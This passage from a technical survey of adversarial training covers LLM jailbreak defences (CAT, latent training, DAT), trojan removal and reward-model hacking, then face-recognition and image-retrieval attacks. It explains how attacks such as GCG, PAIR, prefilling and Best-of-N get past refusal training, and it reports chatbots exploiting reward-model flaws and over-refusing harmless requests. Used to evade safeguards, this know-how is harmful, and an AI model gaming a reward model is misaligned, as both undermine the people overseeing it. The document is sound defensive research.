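In 2023, Altinisik and colleagues compared training language models on altered text with training them on perturbed embeddings. Models trained on altered text resisted attacks better, while those trained on perturbed embeddings gained more accuracy on unaltered text. Perturbing embeddings therefore seemed to improve classifiers' accuracy more than their robustness.

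### Continuous adversarial training

Interest in robustness returned with chatbots. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, and attackers look for jailbreaks, which are wordings that get past this training. A jailbreak does not have to resemble the original request, so no perturbation budget limits the attacker. The defender's task is simpler in one way, because refusal is the right response to every version of a harmful request.

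The first adversarial training method to work well here, R2D2, trains on jailbreaks found by GCG. GCG searches much as HotFlip does, but for tokens to append to a request, and it tests hundreds of candidates at each step. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, replaced this search with PGD on the embeddings. Their method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), works as follows:

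1. Take a harmful request x, a harmful answer ŷ and a refusal y, which was always "Sorry, I can't do that."
2. Add a perturbation to the embedding of every token in the request, and adjust the perturbations for ten steps to make the harmful answer more likely.
3. Keep each token's perturbation within a fixed Euclidean length. For Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, the limit was 5% of the average length of a token embedding.
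4. Update the model to make the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely under the perturbation, while also training it on ordinary conversations.

Leaving out the weights on each term, the loss is

$$L = -\log p(y \mid x+\delta) + \log p(\hat y \mid x+\delta) - \log p(y_u \mid x_u)$$

where δ stands for all the perturbations, and x_u and y_u are an ordinary request and its answer. Suppose that under attack the refusal has a probability of 0.2 and the harmful answer 0.6. The first two terms then add up to 1.61 − 0.51 = 1.10. Training can always lower the second term further by making the harmful answer still less likely. In early trials this term tended to dominate, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore capped it, and used seven ordinary examples for every harmful one.

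A second version, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the trained model with the original one:

$$h = \log\frac{p(y \mid x+\delta)}{p_0(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{p(\hat y \mid x+\delta)}{p_0(\hat y \mid x)}, \qquad L = \Big(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

Here p₀ is the original model's probability for the unperturbed request. With β = 0.25, the loss is zero when h = 2, meaning training has multiplied the odds of the refusal against the harmful answer by e², or about 7.4. Unlike the second term of the CAT loss, this loss gives training a stopping point.

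| Training cost | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes through the model per adversarial example | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Passes over the whole of training | 165.6 million | 0.23 million | 0.55 million |
| Time per weight update | 1,568 seconds | 3.2 seconds | 3.2 seconds |

The saving of 299 times that Xhonneux and colleagues emphasise is the figure for CAPO. By the same count, CAT saves about 700 times.

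They tested the models on 40 harmful requests with three attacks, GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. AutoDAN improves jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly. They also counted how many of 40 harmless requests, phrased like the harmful ones, each model answered.

| Model | GCG success | AutoDAN success | PAIR success | Harmless requests answered |
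|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Gemma-2B | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 100% |
| Gemma-2B, CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 100% |
| Gemma-2B, CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 97.5% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 65% |
| Phi-3-mini, CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% |

Robustness to altered vectors clearly carried over to attacks made of real tokens, at least for GCG. This depended on the perturbations. CAPO with a single attack step lowered GCG's success against Gemma by 62.5 points, while the same training without perturbations lowered it by only 2.5. Protection against PAIR was less consistent, perhaps because PAIR can reword the whole request and so move it far from the training examples.

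Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between models' losses under continuous attack and under GCG, and suggest using the continuous attack as a proxy for GCG because it needs less compute. Their p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation was computed from only four models, all versions of Gemma.

### Latent adversarial training

Casper and colleagues, whose latent training did well on ImageNet, also perturbed language models at an early hidden layer, after the embeddings. They measured the trade-off between clean and robust performance by the area under a curve of the best results. On images, latent training improved this area by 68% more than pixel-level training did. For a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, tested on adversarial texts written by people, it improved the area by only 1.1% more than embedding-level training did.

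They also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to remove its trojans. Latent training worked better than embedding-level training on one dataset and worse on another, even though the trojans were the same. Each method strengthened the trojans in some runs.

Casper and colleagues used untargeted perturbations, which make the desired text less likely without favouring any particular alternative. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, used targeted ones instead. With the network split into h and g as before, the attack looks for

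$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} L\big(g(h(x)+\delta),\, \hat y\big)$$

This is the perturbation that makes the harmful answer ŷ most likely. Training then makes the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely, as in CAT.

The perturbations enter the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed four layers at once, spaced roughly evenly through the network, each with its own ℓ2 limit. They perturbed only the request's token positions, because the attack and the training use different target responses. To keep Llama-3-8B useful, they penalised differences between its predictions and the original model's on ordinary conversations.

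| Llama-3-8B | PAIR success | Prefilling success | GCG success | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.9% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 63.8% |
| Refusal training | 14.3% | 13.5% | 3.9% | 63.9% |
| Refusal training with embedding and latent perturbations | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% | 61.3% |

A prefilling attack supplies the opening words of the model's answer. The perturbations helped against all three attacks, but the Llama-3 comparison does not separate the effect of the latent perturbations from the effect of the embedding perturbations used with them. Sheshadri and colleagues could still find jailbreaks by hand.

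The full method took nine times as many passes through the model as plain refusal training, while R2D2 took 6,558 times as many. R2D2 used about 36 times as many GPU hours as the full method.

Even so, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* that the attack, at eight steps of PGD, accounts for about two-thirds of the computation in latent training. Working with text classifiers, they computed the perturbations on a smaller copy of the network, with a quarter of the neurons in its feed-forward blocks removed, and used them to train the full network. They also froze the full network and trained only a small correction to its activations. Together these changes cut computation per step by 29.6%, with a moderate loss of robustness. The correction had to cover several tokens at the end of the text, because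 when it covered only the last one, the attention mechanism carried the disturbance in from earlier tokens.

### Lost usefulness

A model that refuses everything resists every jailbreak, so attack success rates mean little without a measure of usefulness. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the usual measures can fail to detect excessive refusal, because researchers often test safety with the chat template, the formatting that marks a conversation, but test knowledge without it. A model may then refuse nearly everything in conversation and still score well on a knowledge test.

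For example, a version of Zephyr-7B trained with R2D2 answered only 42.5% of the 40 harmless requests. It refused "Tell me a story" but complied with "Could you please tell me a story?", and polite phrasing also got it to answer a harmful request that it had refused as a command. It had apparently learned to refuse commands, since most of the harmful training examples were phrased that way.

Continuous methods can have similar effects. Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Personality Alignment*, measured usefulness after both kinds of training.

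| Model | Harmless requests answered | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 78% | 24.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 67% | 22.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, latent training | 13% | 7.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 99% | 75.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 92% | 67.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, latent training | 92% | 45.8% |

The 13% figure is hard to reconcile with Sheshadri and colleagues' results, in which a latently trained Llama-2 complied with 96% of harmless requests. The two tests used different requests, and the R2D2 example shows how much wording can matter. Llama-3's loss in mathematics is easy to miss because its MMLU score fell by less than two points.

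Le and colleagues propose training on personality statements instead of harmful requests. They apply latent perturbations while training the model to agree with statements such as "I choose words with care" and disagree with undesirable ones. Training on only 66 statements reduced GCG's success against Llama-3 from 27% to zero and PAIR's from 25% to 3%, while the mathematics score fell only to 73.7%. It helped Llama-2 much less, lowering GCG's success from 40% to 34%. The personality-trained Llama-3 also still refused 97.3% of harmless requests designed to look harmful, hardly better than the 99.6% after ordinary latent training.

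### The gap between vectors and words

Perturbing embeddings gave patchy protection against PAIR, which suggested that it misses some realistic attacks. *MixAT* (2025) therefore combines continuous perturbations with discrete changes to the text. One version paraphrases a harmful request and then perturbs the paraphrase's embeddings, so the training covers a neighbourhood around the paraphrase as well as the original.

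Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, changed how training combines its examples. Their method, WARDEN, gives more weight to those with the highest adversarial loss. It replaces the average loss with

$$\lambda\varepsilon + (\lambda+\kappa)\,\log\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\exp\Big(\frac{L}{\lambda+\kappa}\Big)\Big]$$

Here ε limits how far the weights can move from equal, κ keeps the calculation stable, and λ adapts during training. Suppose two examples have losses of 1 and 3. If λ + κ = 10, the harder example gets 55% of the weight, close to the 50% it would get in an ordinary average. If λ + κ = 1, it gets 88%.

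The attack success rates reported for WARDEN are averages over four kinds of attack: direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. On Mistral-7B, WARDEN lowered the success rate against CAPO from 44.1% to 20.6%. On Llama-3-8B, one variant lowered the rate against CAT from 6.25% to zero, but the model then answered only 65% of harmless requests. On the same model, WARDEN lowered the rate against MixAT from 3.1% to 1.25% and slightly raised average usefulness.

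A different attack gives less encouraging results than those rates. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue that training has concentrated on the worst perturbation around each example and neglected the shortage of examples. The available harmful requests are a small sample of what people might write, so a translation or a simple rewording can be unlike anything the model has seen. WARDEN gives some examples more weight but does not add the missing ones.

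To find more examples, Hu and colleagues used a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage and so can generate requests that might have come before a given harmful answer. They generated 1,000 requests for each of 100 harmful behaviours, kept the 16 that worked best against the target model, and ran continuous adversarial training on them. They call this distributional adversarial training (DAT).

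The table shows attack success against Llama-3-8B on 100 other harmful requests. Best-of-N tries many random variations of a request. The "any attack" column counts a request as broken if at least one attack, including the direct request, succeeded. The last column comes from XSTest, a test for excessive refusal.

| Llama-3-8B | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Diffusion-written requests | Any attack | XSTest compliance |
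|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Latent training | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| *MixAT* with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Diffusion-written requests only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

The fifth row shows that without the continuous perturbations, training on diffusion-written requests protected the model from the diffusion attack but left it vulnerable to Best-of-N. On the larger Qwen2.5-14B, at least one attack succeeded on 93% of requests with CAT, 75% with *MixAT* and 18% with DAT.

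DAT's lead comes almost entirely from the diffusion attack, which uses the same method that generated DAT's training requests. Adversarial augmentation had the same advantage in the text-classification experiments. GCG was slightly more successful against DAT than against CAT. The results show that CAT and MixAT leave a large gap in robustness, but not that DAT would close it against an unfamiliar attack.

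Training on 16 requests per behaviour instead of one lowered the diffusion attack's success rate from 54% to 22%. At equal levels of compliance, training on the 16 most effective requests blocked 78% of these attacks, compared with 39% for the 16 least effective.

Hu and colleagues also prove that if the loss never exceeds M in absolute value, and the diffusion model's requests differ from the real distribution by at most ε on average, then the training objective differs from the true risk by at most 2Mε. But ε is hard to estimate, because the real distribution covers everything that people might write.

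### A theory of why embedding perturbations help

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) studies a simplified transformer that learns a linear rule from examples in its input. For instance, given the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6) and the query 4, it should answer 12. An attacker can alter the last few examples, much as a jailbreak can add tokens to the end of a request.

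In Fu and Wang's analysis, the network first multiplies each example by an embedding matrix W, and training perturbs the resulting embeddings by up to ε. They prove an upper bound on the error under attacks on the original examples, and show that this bound falls as ε grows. Training on larger embedding perturbations can therefore protect against changes to the examples themselves.

The bound also depends on the singular values of W, which describe how much it stretches inputs in different directions. The bound is better when these values are neither too large nor too small. This is consistent with a problem in image networks, where a single latent budget can be too small in directions that the encoder stretches and too large in others.

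Fu and Wang therefore added a penalty to CAT on the variance of the singular values. Across six language models and six jailbreak attacks, they report a better balance between robustness and usefulness than with CAT alone.

The theory only partly explains the transfer to real words. Its examples are continuous numbers even before the embedding, so the theory relates one continuous space to another. A real jailbreak switches between tokens whose vectors may be far apart, and the theorem doesn't show that the training radius covers such distances.

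### Search and reward models

Measuring robustness is easier for models that score text than for chatbots, because nobody has to judge whether an answer is harmful. Tamber and colleagues studied retrievers, which embed queries and passages separately and compare the embeddings; rerankers, which read a query and a passage together; and reward models, which score a chatbot's answers. An attack succeeds if, for example, an irrelevant passage ranks first or a bad answer outscores a good one.

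Their embedding-level training starts from a random perturbation within an ℓ2 limit and takes one gradient step that raises the ranking loss. The model then trains on the sum of the clean and perturbed losses. This can improve both robustness and ordinary performance, as FreeLB did. But it gives little protection against content injection, in which an attacker inserts new text, because a small change to existing vectors doesn't resemble an added sentence. For example, an attacker can make an irrelevant passage look relevant by copying the search query into it.

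Tamber and colleagues covered such attacks with a penalty for altered text that scores higher than the original:

$$L_{\text{hinge}} = \max\big(0,\; s(x') - s(x)\big)^2$$

Here s is the model's score. If an unrelated sentence raises a passage's score from 2.0 to 2.5, the penalty is 0.25. If the score falls, there is no penalty. For injected queries, the comparison is with a relevant passage's score instead.

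The combined training used embedding perturbations, character changes, token swaps and injections, and could outperform training against only the attack being tested. When a chatbot is trained with a reward model, it can learn to exploit the model's flaws and earn high scores for poor answers. Applying the combined training to reward models reduced this problem and produced better-behaved chatbots.

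### Models that reason in vectors

Some newer language models replace written-out reasoning with a short series of continuous vectors, which takes far less computation. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes them easier to attack. The team used GCG to find five tokens that push the model towards a wrong answer when placed before a mathematics problem.

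On GSM8K, the prefix lowered the accuracy of CODI, which reasons in vectors, from 56.00% to 3.89%. Llama-3.2-1B, the model CODI is built on, writes out its reasoning, and its accuracy fell only from 40.67% to 25.33%. The other four text models that reason in vectors also kept less than a fifth of their accuracy. The prefixes changed the reasoning vectors substantially, so these vectors are a natural place to try latent adversarial training.

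In models that reason about pictures, however, the attacks hardly changed the reasoning vectors. Changing each pixel by at most 4/255 still lowered the accuracy of one such model, Monet, from 70% to 3.3% on a visual search test. The accuracy of Monet's base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reasons in words, fell from 42% to 8.7%. Replacing the visual models' reasoning vectors with zeros had almost no effect on accuracy, so training that made the vectors more stable would probably do little to make these models more robust.

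## Face recognition and image retrieval

Face-recognition systems take ordinary photographs as input, so they lack only one of the four conditions that image defences rely on, a fixed list of labels. A passport gate has to handle travellers who were not in its training data, and a shop's image search has to find products that went on sale after training ended. Both compare embeddings instead of choosing a class.

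### Deciding by distance

Face recognition networks still train on a list of people. CASIA-WebFace, a common training set, contains 494,414 photographs of 10,575 people. A network learns to tell them apart using one weight vector per person, which acts much like a prototype. None of these vectors represents a new user, so the deployed system uses only the feature extractor. The embedding of a reference photograph takes the place of a prototype, as in voice login.

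Face verification asks whether two photographs x₁ and x₂ show the same person. The network f gives every embedding a length of 1, and the system computes the squared distance

$$D = \|f(x_1) - f(x_2)\|_2^2 = 2 - 2\cos\big(f(x_1), f(x_2)\big)$$

It accepts the pair if D is below a threshold δ. *RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of attacks on face recognition, sets each model's threshold to suit LFW, a standard test with 3,000 pairs of photographs of the same person and 3,000 pairs of different people. The threshold for a public version of ArcFace, a widely used model, is 1.432, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.284.

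The system accepts two photographs as the same person when the squared distance between their embeddings is below 1.432. Two photographs of one person with a cosine of 0.5 have a squared distance of 1.0, so the system accepts them. A dodging attack alters one photograph so that the system no longer recognises the person, which here means raising the squared distance from 1.0 to above 1.432. An impersonation attack alters a photograph to match somebody else's. If the embeddings of two strangers are at right angles, their squared distance is 2, and the attack has to bring it below 1.432.

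The threshold is chosen rather than learned, unlike the boundary between two trained classes. *FaceGuard* (Deb, Liu and Jain, 2020) sets ArcFace's threshold at a cosine similarity of 0.36, or a squared distance of 1.28, so that only 0.1% of pairs of different people are accepted as matches. With this threshold, the dodger in the example has a shorter distance to move than before and the impersonator a longer one, although the network is the same. A stricter threshold can therefore be mistaken for better robustness if a test includes only impersonation.

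Standard attacks also need changes. AutoAttack cannot run unmodified because its losses use class scores, which a verification system does not produce. Yang and colleagues ran gradient attacks on the distance, maximising it for dodging and minimising it for impersonation. They also adapted the Carlini and Wagner attack to search for a small perturbation that moves the distance across the threshold.

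### Compact identities, little robustness

Face researchers were already training networks to form tight, well-separated clusters, because this helps them recognise new people. ArcFace's loss is

$$L = -\log\frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y+m)}+\sum_{k\ne y}e^{s\cos\theta_k}}$$

Here θ_k is the angle between the embedding and the weight vector of person k, y is the correct person, s is a scale and m is a margin. Suppose an embedding lies 40° from the correct person's vector and 60° from another person's. Without a margin, the correct person's cosine of 0.77 exceeds the other's 0.50. With a margin of 30°, the loss replaces 40° with 70°, whose cosine is only 0.34, so training keeps pulling the embedding towards the correct vector. CosFace works similarly but subtracts the margin from the cosine.

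If compact clusters made a network robust, these models would resist attack. Yang and colleagues tested 15 undefended models, including five that shared an architecture but used different losses. For each pair of photographs, they searched for the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation size at which a 20-step gradient attack changed the model's decision. The table gives the medians on LFW, in brightness levels out of 255.

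| Loss (same architecture) | Clean accuracy | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, no margin | 99.6% | 1.66 | 1.41 |
| SphereFace | 99.6% | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| AM-Softmax | 99.2% | 1.41 | 0.92 |
| CosFace | 99.7% | 1.78 | 1.09 |
| ArcFace | 99.7% | 1.72 | 1.25 |

Every model failed on half the pairs with pixel changes of less than two levels, while the usual budget on CIFAR-10 is eight. Margins hardly affected dodging and made impersonation slightly easier. Training settings or chance, rather than the losses themselves, could explain much of even these small differences, because AM-Softmax and CosFace have the same formula but their results differ by about a fifth.

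Yang and colleagues concluded that architecture matters more than the loss, and that larger networks tend to be more robust. Their figures support the first conclusion for dodging but not for impersonation. Among models trained with CosFace's loss, the median for dodging ranged from 1.17 to 1.78 levels across architectures, a wider spread than the one between losses in the table. For impersonation, it ranged only from 0.77 to 1.09, a narrower spread than between losses.

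They also describe impersonation as harder than dodging, but in these white-box tests impersonation took a smaller perturbation than dodging for 14 of the 15 models. The exception was FaceNet, which learns from triplets of photographs.

Different face networks rely on different parts of the face, so a transfer attack that concentrates on one network's most important region may have little effect on another. Yang and colleagues therefore hid four small squares around facial landmarks, such as the eyes and nose, at each attack step, which forced the attack to use the rest of the face too. These perturbations transferred better than those of standard attacks. Models trained with similar angular-margin losses were also vulnerable to one another's adversarial examples, so the popularity of these losses may help attackers.

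### Adversarial training on unfamiliar faces

Yang and colleagues also tested nine defended models. Six used adversarial training on CASIA-WebFace with perturbations of up to 8/255. The training attack raised the loss for classifying people in the training set, while the test attack changed the distance the network computed between two photographs. Nearly all the people in the test photographs were new to the network.

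| Adversarial training | Clean accuracy | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, no margin | 91.3% | 10.34 | 10.23 |
| TRADES | 91.0% | 10.59 | 10.30 |
| PGD with SphereFace | 88.9% | 9.88 | 12.69 |
| PGD with AM-Softmax | 85.0% | 9.88 | 10.64 |
| PGD with CosFace | 86.2% | 9.83 | 10.02 |
| PGD with ArcFace | 87.7% | 9.89 | 11.42 |

Robustness carried over to new people, since the median attack now needed about ten brightness levels. But the error rate, which would be 50% with random guessing, rose from less than 1% for most undefended models to between 9% and 15%, which few border agencies or banks would accept. Defences that only transform the input kept accuracy above 99% but gave much less protection. The best of them, which adds randomness to the input, raised the median for dodging to about 4.6 levels.

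The last four rows are the closest available evidence on prototype-based robust training with unseen identities. Training pulled attacked photographs towards one vector per person, with a margin, and testing used different people. Compared with PGD training without a margin, the margins made dodging slightly easier, usually made impersonation harder, and lowered clean accuracy by 2.4 to 6.3 points. A stricter threshold would also make dodging easier and impersonation harder, so the results do not show that the geometry itself added robustness.

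They also do not establish how Adv-DPNP would perform on new people, since it was tested on the same classes it was trained on. Unlike Adv-DPNP, these face models have no separate distance penalty and update their weight vectors on attacked photographs.

Deb and colleagues found a smaller loss of accuracy, but they used a much weaker form of adversarial training. Training FaceNet with FGSM lowered its accuracy on LFW from 99.13% to 98.27%. Their results for ArcFace were worse. Adversarial training lowered its true accept rate, the share of same-person pairs that pass the threshold, from 99.82% to 96.42% on unaltered pairs, and from 34.27% to 11.23% when an attack had altered one of the photographs.

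That second result conflicts with RobFR, where adversarial training gave the best protection. The choice of attacks may explain the difference. Deb and colleagues averaged over six attacks, including one that warps the shape of the face and others that use a generator to alter regions such as the eyes and mouth. There is no reason to expect training against small pixel changes to protect against these.

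The FaceGuard defence leaves the face recogniser unchanged. One network generates varied adversarial faces, a second learns to detect them, and a third, the purifier, learns to remove the perturbations. With FaceGuard, the ArcFace recogniser's true accept rate was 77.46% under attack and 99.81% on unaltered pairs. However, the six attacks targeted only ArcFace, not the detector or the purifier. Tramèr and colleagues' results on other defences suggest that an attack targeting all three together would succeed considerably more often.

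### One altered image, many losses

Image retrieval ranks a gallery of candidate images by their distance to a query. Researchers usually measure performance by Recall@1, the share of queries whose nearest neighbour belongs to the right class. Three datasets recur in this work: CUB (11,788 photographs of 200 bird species), CARS (16,185 photographs of 196 car models) and SOP (120,053 photographs of 22,634 products on eBay). Half the classes are used for training and the other half for testing, so no test class appears in training.

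A classifier's loss on one image depends only on that image and its label, so adversarial training can attack each image separately. Panum, Wang and colleagues point out in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning* that retrieval networks learn from pairs or triplets of images, so changing one image changes the loss of every pair or triplet that contains it. In a batch of 112 images with two per class, each image belongs to 111 pairs and 330 triplets.

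These losses can conflict. Moving a photograph of a sparrow away from the other sparrow makes some triplets harder, but if the move also takes it further from a finch, the triplets in which it is the finch's negative example become easier. The most damaging change to one image also depends on how the attack changes the others. Mao and colleagues avoided this problem in classifiers by computing the attack from the classification loss alone.

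Panum and colleagues considered three ways to define robust training:

- Attack all the images together to maximise the total loss. This matches the original idea most closely but takes far too much computation.
- Attack one member of each pair or triplet and leave the others unchanged.
- Keep the ordinary loss and add a penalty on how far an allowed change can move an image's embedding.

In their main experiments, they attacked only the positive, the image that should lie close to the anchor. Attacking negatives could bring them so close to the anchor that training became unstable. To save time, they used a single gradient step from a random starting point. The table shows Recall@1 with the contrastive loss, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes other pairs apart.

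| Dataset | Ordinary, clean | Robust, clean | Ordinary, attacked | Robust, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 59.1% | 58.2% | 3.9% | 20.3% |
| CARS | 74.0% | 72.1% | 1.4% | 35.7% |
| SOP | 71.8% | 66.7% | 0.7% | 53.6% |

The method worked with little loss of clean performance, and the contrastive loss did much better on SOP than the triplet loss, which reached only 39.3% under attack. But the test was mild, with five steps of PGD and a budget of 0.01, less than a third of 8/255, and it only moved each image away from its nearest correct match. Stronger or more varied attacks might lower these figures considerably.

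### Attacks on the ranking

An attacker may care more about where one item ranks than about which item is the nearest neighbour. Zhou, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Ranking Attack and Defense*, give the example of a seller who alters a product photograph so that it appears higher in search results, or alters a competitor's so that it appears lower. Someone who intercepts a customer's query image could do the same by altering the query.

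An item's rank is a whole number and has no useful gradient, so the attack needs a substitute. To raise candidate c for a set of queries Q, it minimises

$$L = \sum_{q \in Q}\sum_{x \in X}\max\big(0,\; d(q,c) - d(q,x)\big)$$

where X is the gallery and d is the distance between embeddings. Suppose c lies 0.9 from a query and three other items lie at 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0. The loss is 0.6 + 0.4 + 0 = 1.0. If the attack brings c to 0.4, the loss falls to 0.1 and c moves from third place to second. At zero, no other item is closer.

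An attack on the query is harder to hide because it can change all the results. For example, a search for a lamp might return shelves and toasters. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a term that keeps the items closest to the original query near the top.

When they applied ordinary adversarial training to these attacks, the training loss diverged, possibly because the adversarial examples were too strong. They turned to something all the attacks share, which is that each has to move an embedding a long way. For every image in a triplet, their defence finds the perturbation that moves its embedding furthest from where it started:

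$$r = \arg\max_{\|r\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; d(x+r,\, x)$$

The network then trains on the triplet of altered images. The attack needs no labels or target, and training with it did converge.

In the table, 0% is the top of the ranking and 100% is the bottom. A randomly chosen candidate starts at 50%, and a candidate that an attacker tries to move down the ranking starts at about 2%. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing.

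| Dataset and attack budget | Training | Clean Recall@1 | Candidate raised to | Candidate lowered to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | Ordinary | 99.1% | 2.1% | 93.9% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Maximum shift | 98.3% | 30.7% | 7.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.3 | Ordinary | 88.8% | 1.3% | 100.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.3 | Maximum shift | 79.6% | 32.5% | 11.2% |
| SOP, 0.01 | Ordinary | 63.1% | 0.0% | 99.7% |
| SOP, 0.01 | Maximum shift | 46.4% | 7.5% | 66.4% |
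| SOP, 0.06 | Maximum shift | 46.4% | 0.1% | 97.3% |

The defence looks strong on MNIST digits and clothing, but on real product photographs even a change of less than three brightness levels defeats it most of the time. It also lowers Recall@1 by almost 17 points.

### Why hard triplets make training collapse

Zhou and Patel (2022), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness for Deep Metric Learning*, measured the difficulty of a triplet by its hardness:

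$$H = d(a,p) - d(a,n)$$

In a triplet, a is the anchor, p the positive and n the negative. The hardness H is the distance from a to p minus the distance from a to n. The triplet loss is max(0, H + γ), and they set the margin γ to 0.2. A clean triplet with distances of 0.5 to the positive and 0.9 to the negative has a hardness of −0.4 and a loss of zero. An attack that changes these distances to 1.2 and 0.4 raises the hardness to 0.8 and the loss to 1.0.

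If many training triplets are like this, the network can reduce the loss by giving every image the same embedding. Both distances are then zero, so the loss is only 0.2 whatever the attacker does. In this state, called model collapse, attacks cannot change the embeddings, but the network cannot retrieve anything.

*Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* (2021) proposed a defence called the anti-collapse triplet. Its attack pulls the positive and the negative towards each other, and training separates them again. Zhou and Patel found this inefficient because the network learns little unless the attack succeeds, which takes many steps. They instead attack the triplet loss directly and stop halfway, by minimising

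$$\max\big(0,\; H_D - \tilde H\big)^2$$

where H̃ is the hardness of the attacked triplet and H_D is a chosen target. The attack makes the triplet harder until it reaches the target, after which the gradient is zero. Setting H_D to 2, the highest possible hardness, gives ordinary adversarial training, and setting it to the triplet's original hardness gives training without attacks.

The best target changes during training. Zhou and Patel raised the target, H_D, from −0.2 to 0 as the loss on the previous batch fell from 0.2 to 0, so a loss of 0.05 gives a target of −0.05. The network therefore trains on weak attacks while it is still learning to tell classes apart, and on stronger ones later. Zhou and Patel added a second loss that keeps each clean anchor closer to its attacked version than to the positive.

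They compared the methods using the empirical robustness score, which was introduced in *Adversarial Attack and Defense in Deep Ranking* and combines the results of a set of attacks. A higher score means greater robustness. All the defences in the table used eight attack steps in training and a budget of 8/255.

| Training | CUB Recall@1 | CUB score | CARS Recall@1 | CARS score | SOP Recall@1 | SOP score |
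|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.9% | 3.8 | 62.5% | 3.6 | 62.9% | 4.0 |
| Maximum shift | 37.1% | 7.9 | 57.1% | 4.4 | 52.7% | 19.0 |
| Anti-collapse triplet | 30.6% | 31.3 | 46.8% | 39.8 | 45.3% | 49.5 |
| Hardness control with second loss | 37.2% | 33.5 | 61.7% | 47.9 | 48.3% | 61.2 |

Controlling the hardness gave the highest score on all three datasets and kept more clean performance than the anti-collapse triplet. On CARS it lost less than a point. Zhou and Patel acknowledge that much of the high Recall@1 comes from how they sampled triplets rather than from the attack. When the anti-collapse method used the same sampling on CUB, its Recall@1 rose to 42.8%, but its score fell to 18.7.

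The score can be misleading on its own. When Zhou and Patel fixed the target at zero from the start, the network collapsed and its Recall@1 on CUB fell to 0.8%, but it still scored 29.7, compared with 32.4 for the working version without the second loss.

The defence still has large weaknesses. On CUB, an attacker could push a top-ranked candidate 40.9% of the way down the list. The figure on SOP was only 4.8%, compared with 99.3% for the undefended network. Under one of the attacks, the second loss also made embeddings more alike, which Zhou and Patel took as a tendency towards collapse. A later paper, *Collapse-Aware Triplet Decoupling for Adversarially Robust Image Retrieval*, criticises their whole approach for avoiding collapse by weakening the attack, because this limits the robustness a network can gain.

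*Advancing Deep Metric Learning Through Multiple Batch Norms And Multi-Targeted Adversarial Examples* (Singh, Kakizaki and Araki, 2022) aims to improve both robustness and retrieval on clean images. Many image networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale activations using the average and spread of the current batch. Attacked images have different statistics from clean ones, so mixing them in a batch can harm performance on both. Singh and colleagues gave each kind of image its own normalisation layers and used only the clean set after training. They also made some adversarial images imitate several wrong classes at once, to teach the network to separate regions where classes overlap.

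They report that Recall@1 on clean images rose by up to 2.95% and robustness by up to 2.12 times over conventional methods. The experiments included ArcFace's loss and tested on classes of birds and cars that were not in the training data. This adds some evidence that training with class vectors can help with new classes. The main robustness test used 20 steps of PGD with a budget of only 0.01.

### A guarantee for new classes

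The triangle-inequality argument that certifies prototype classifiers also works for retrieval, with gallery images in place of trained prototypes. *RetrievalGuard* (Wu, Zhang and Huang, 2022) defines a query's margin as the distance to the nearest gallery image of a wrong class minus the distance to the nearest one of the right class. If these distances are 0.9 and 0.4, the margin is 0.5, and the nearest neighbour stays in the right class as long as the query's embedding moves by less than half the margin, 0.25.

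It remains to limit how far a change in the image can move the embedding. Khalid and Paaßen only encouraged such a limit through training, whereas Wu and colleagues obtain a proven one by smoothing. They add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, compute each copy's embedding and take the average:

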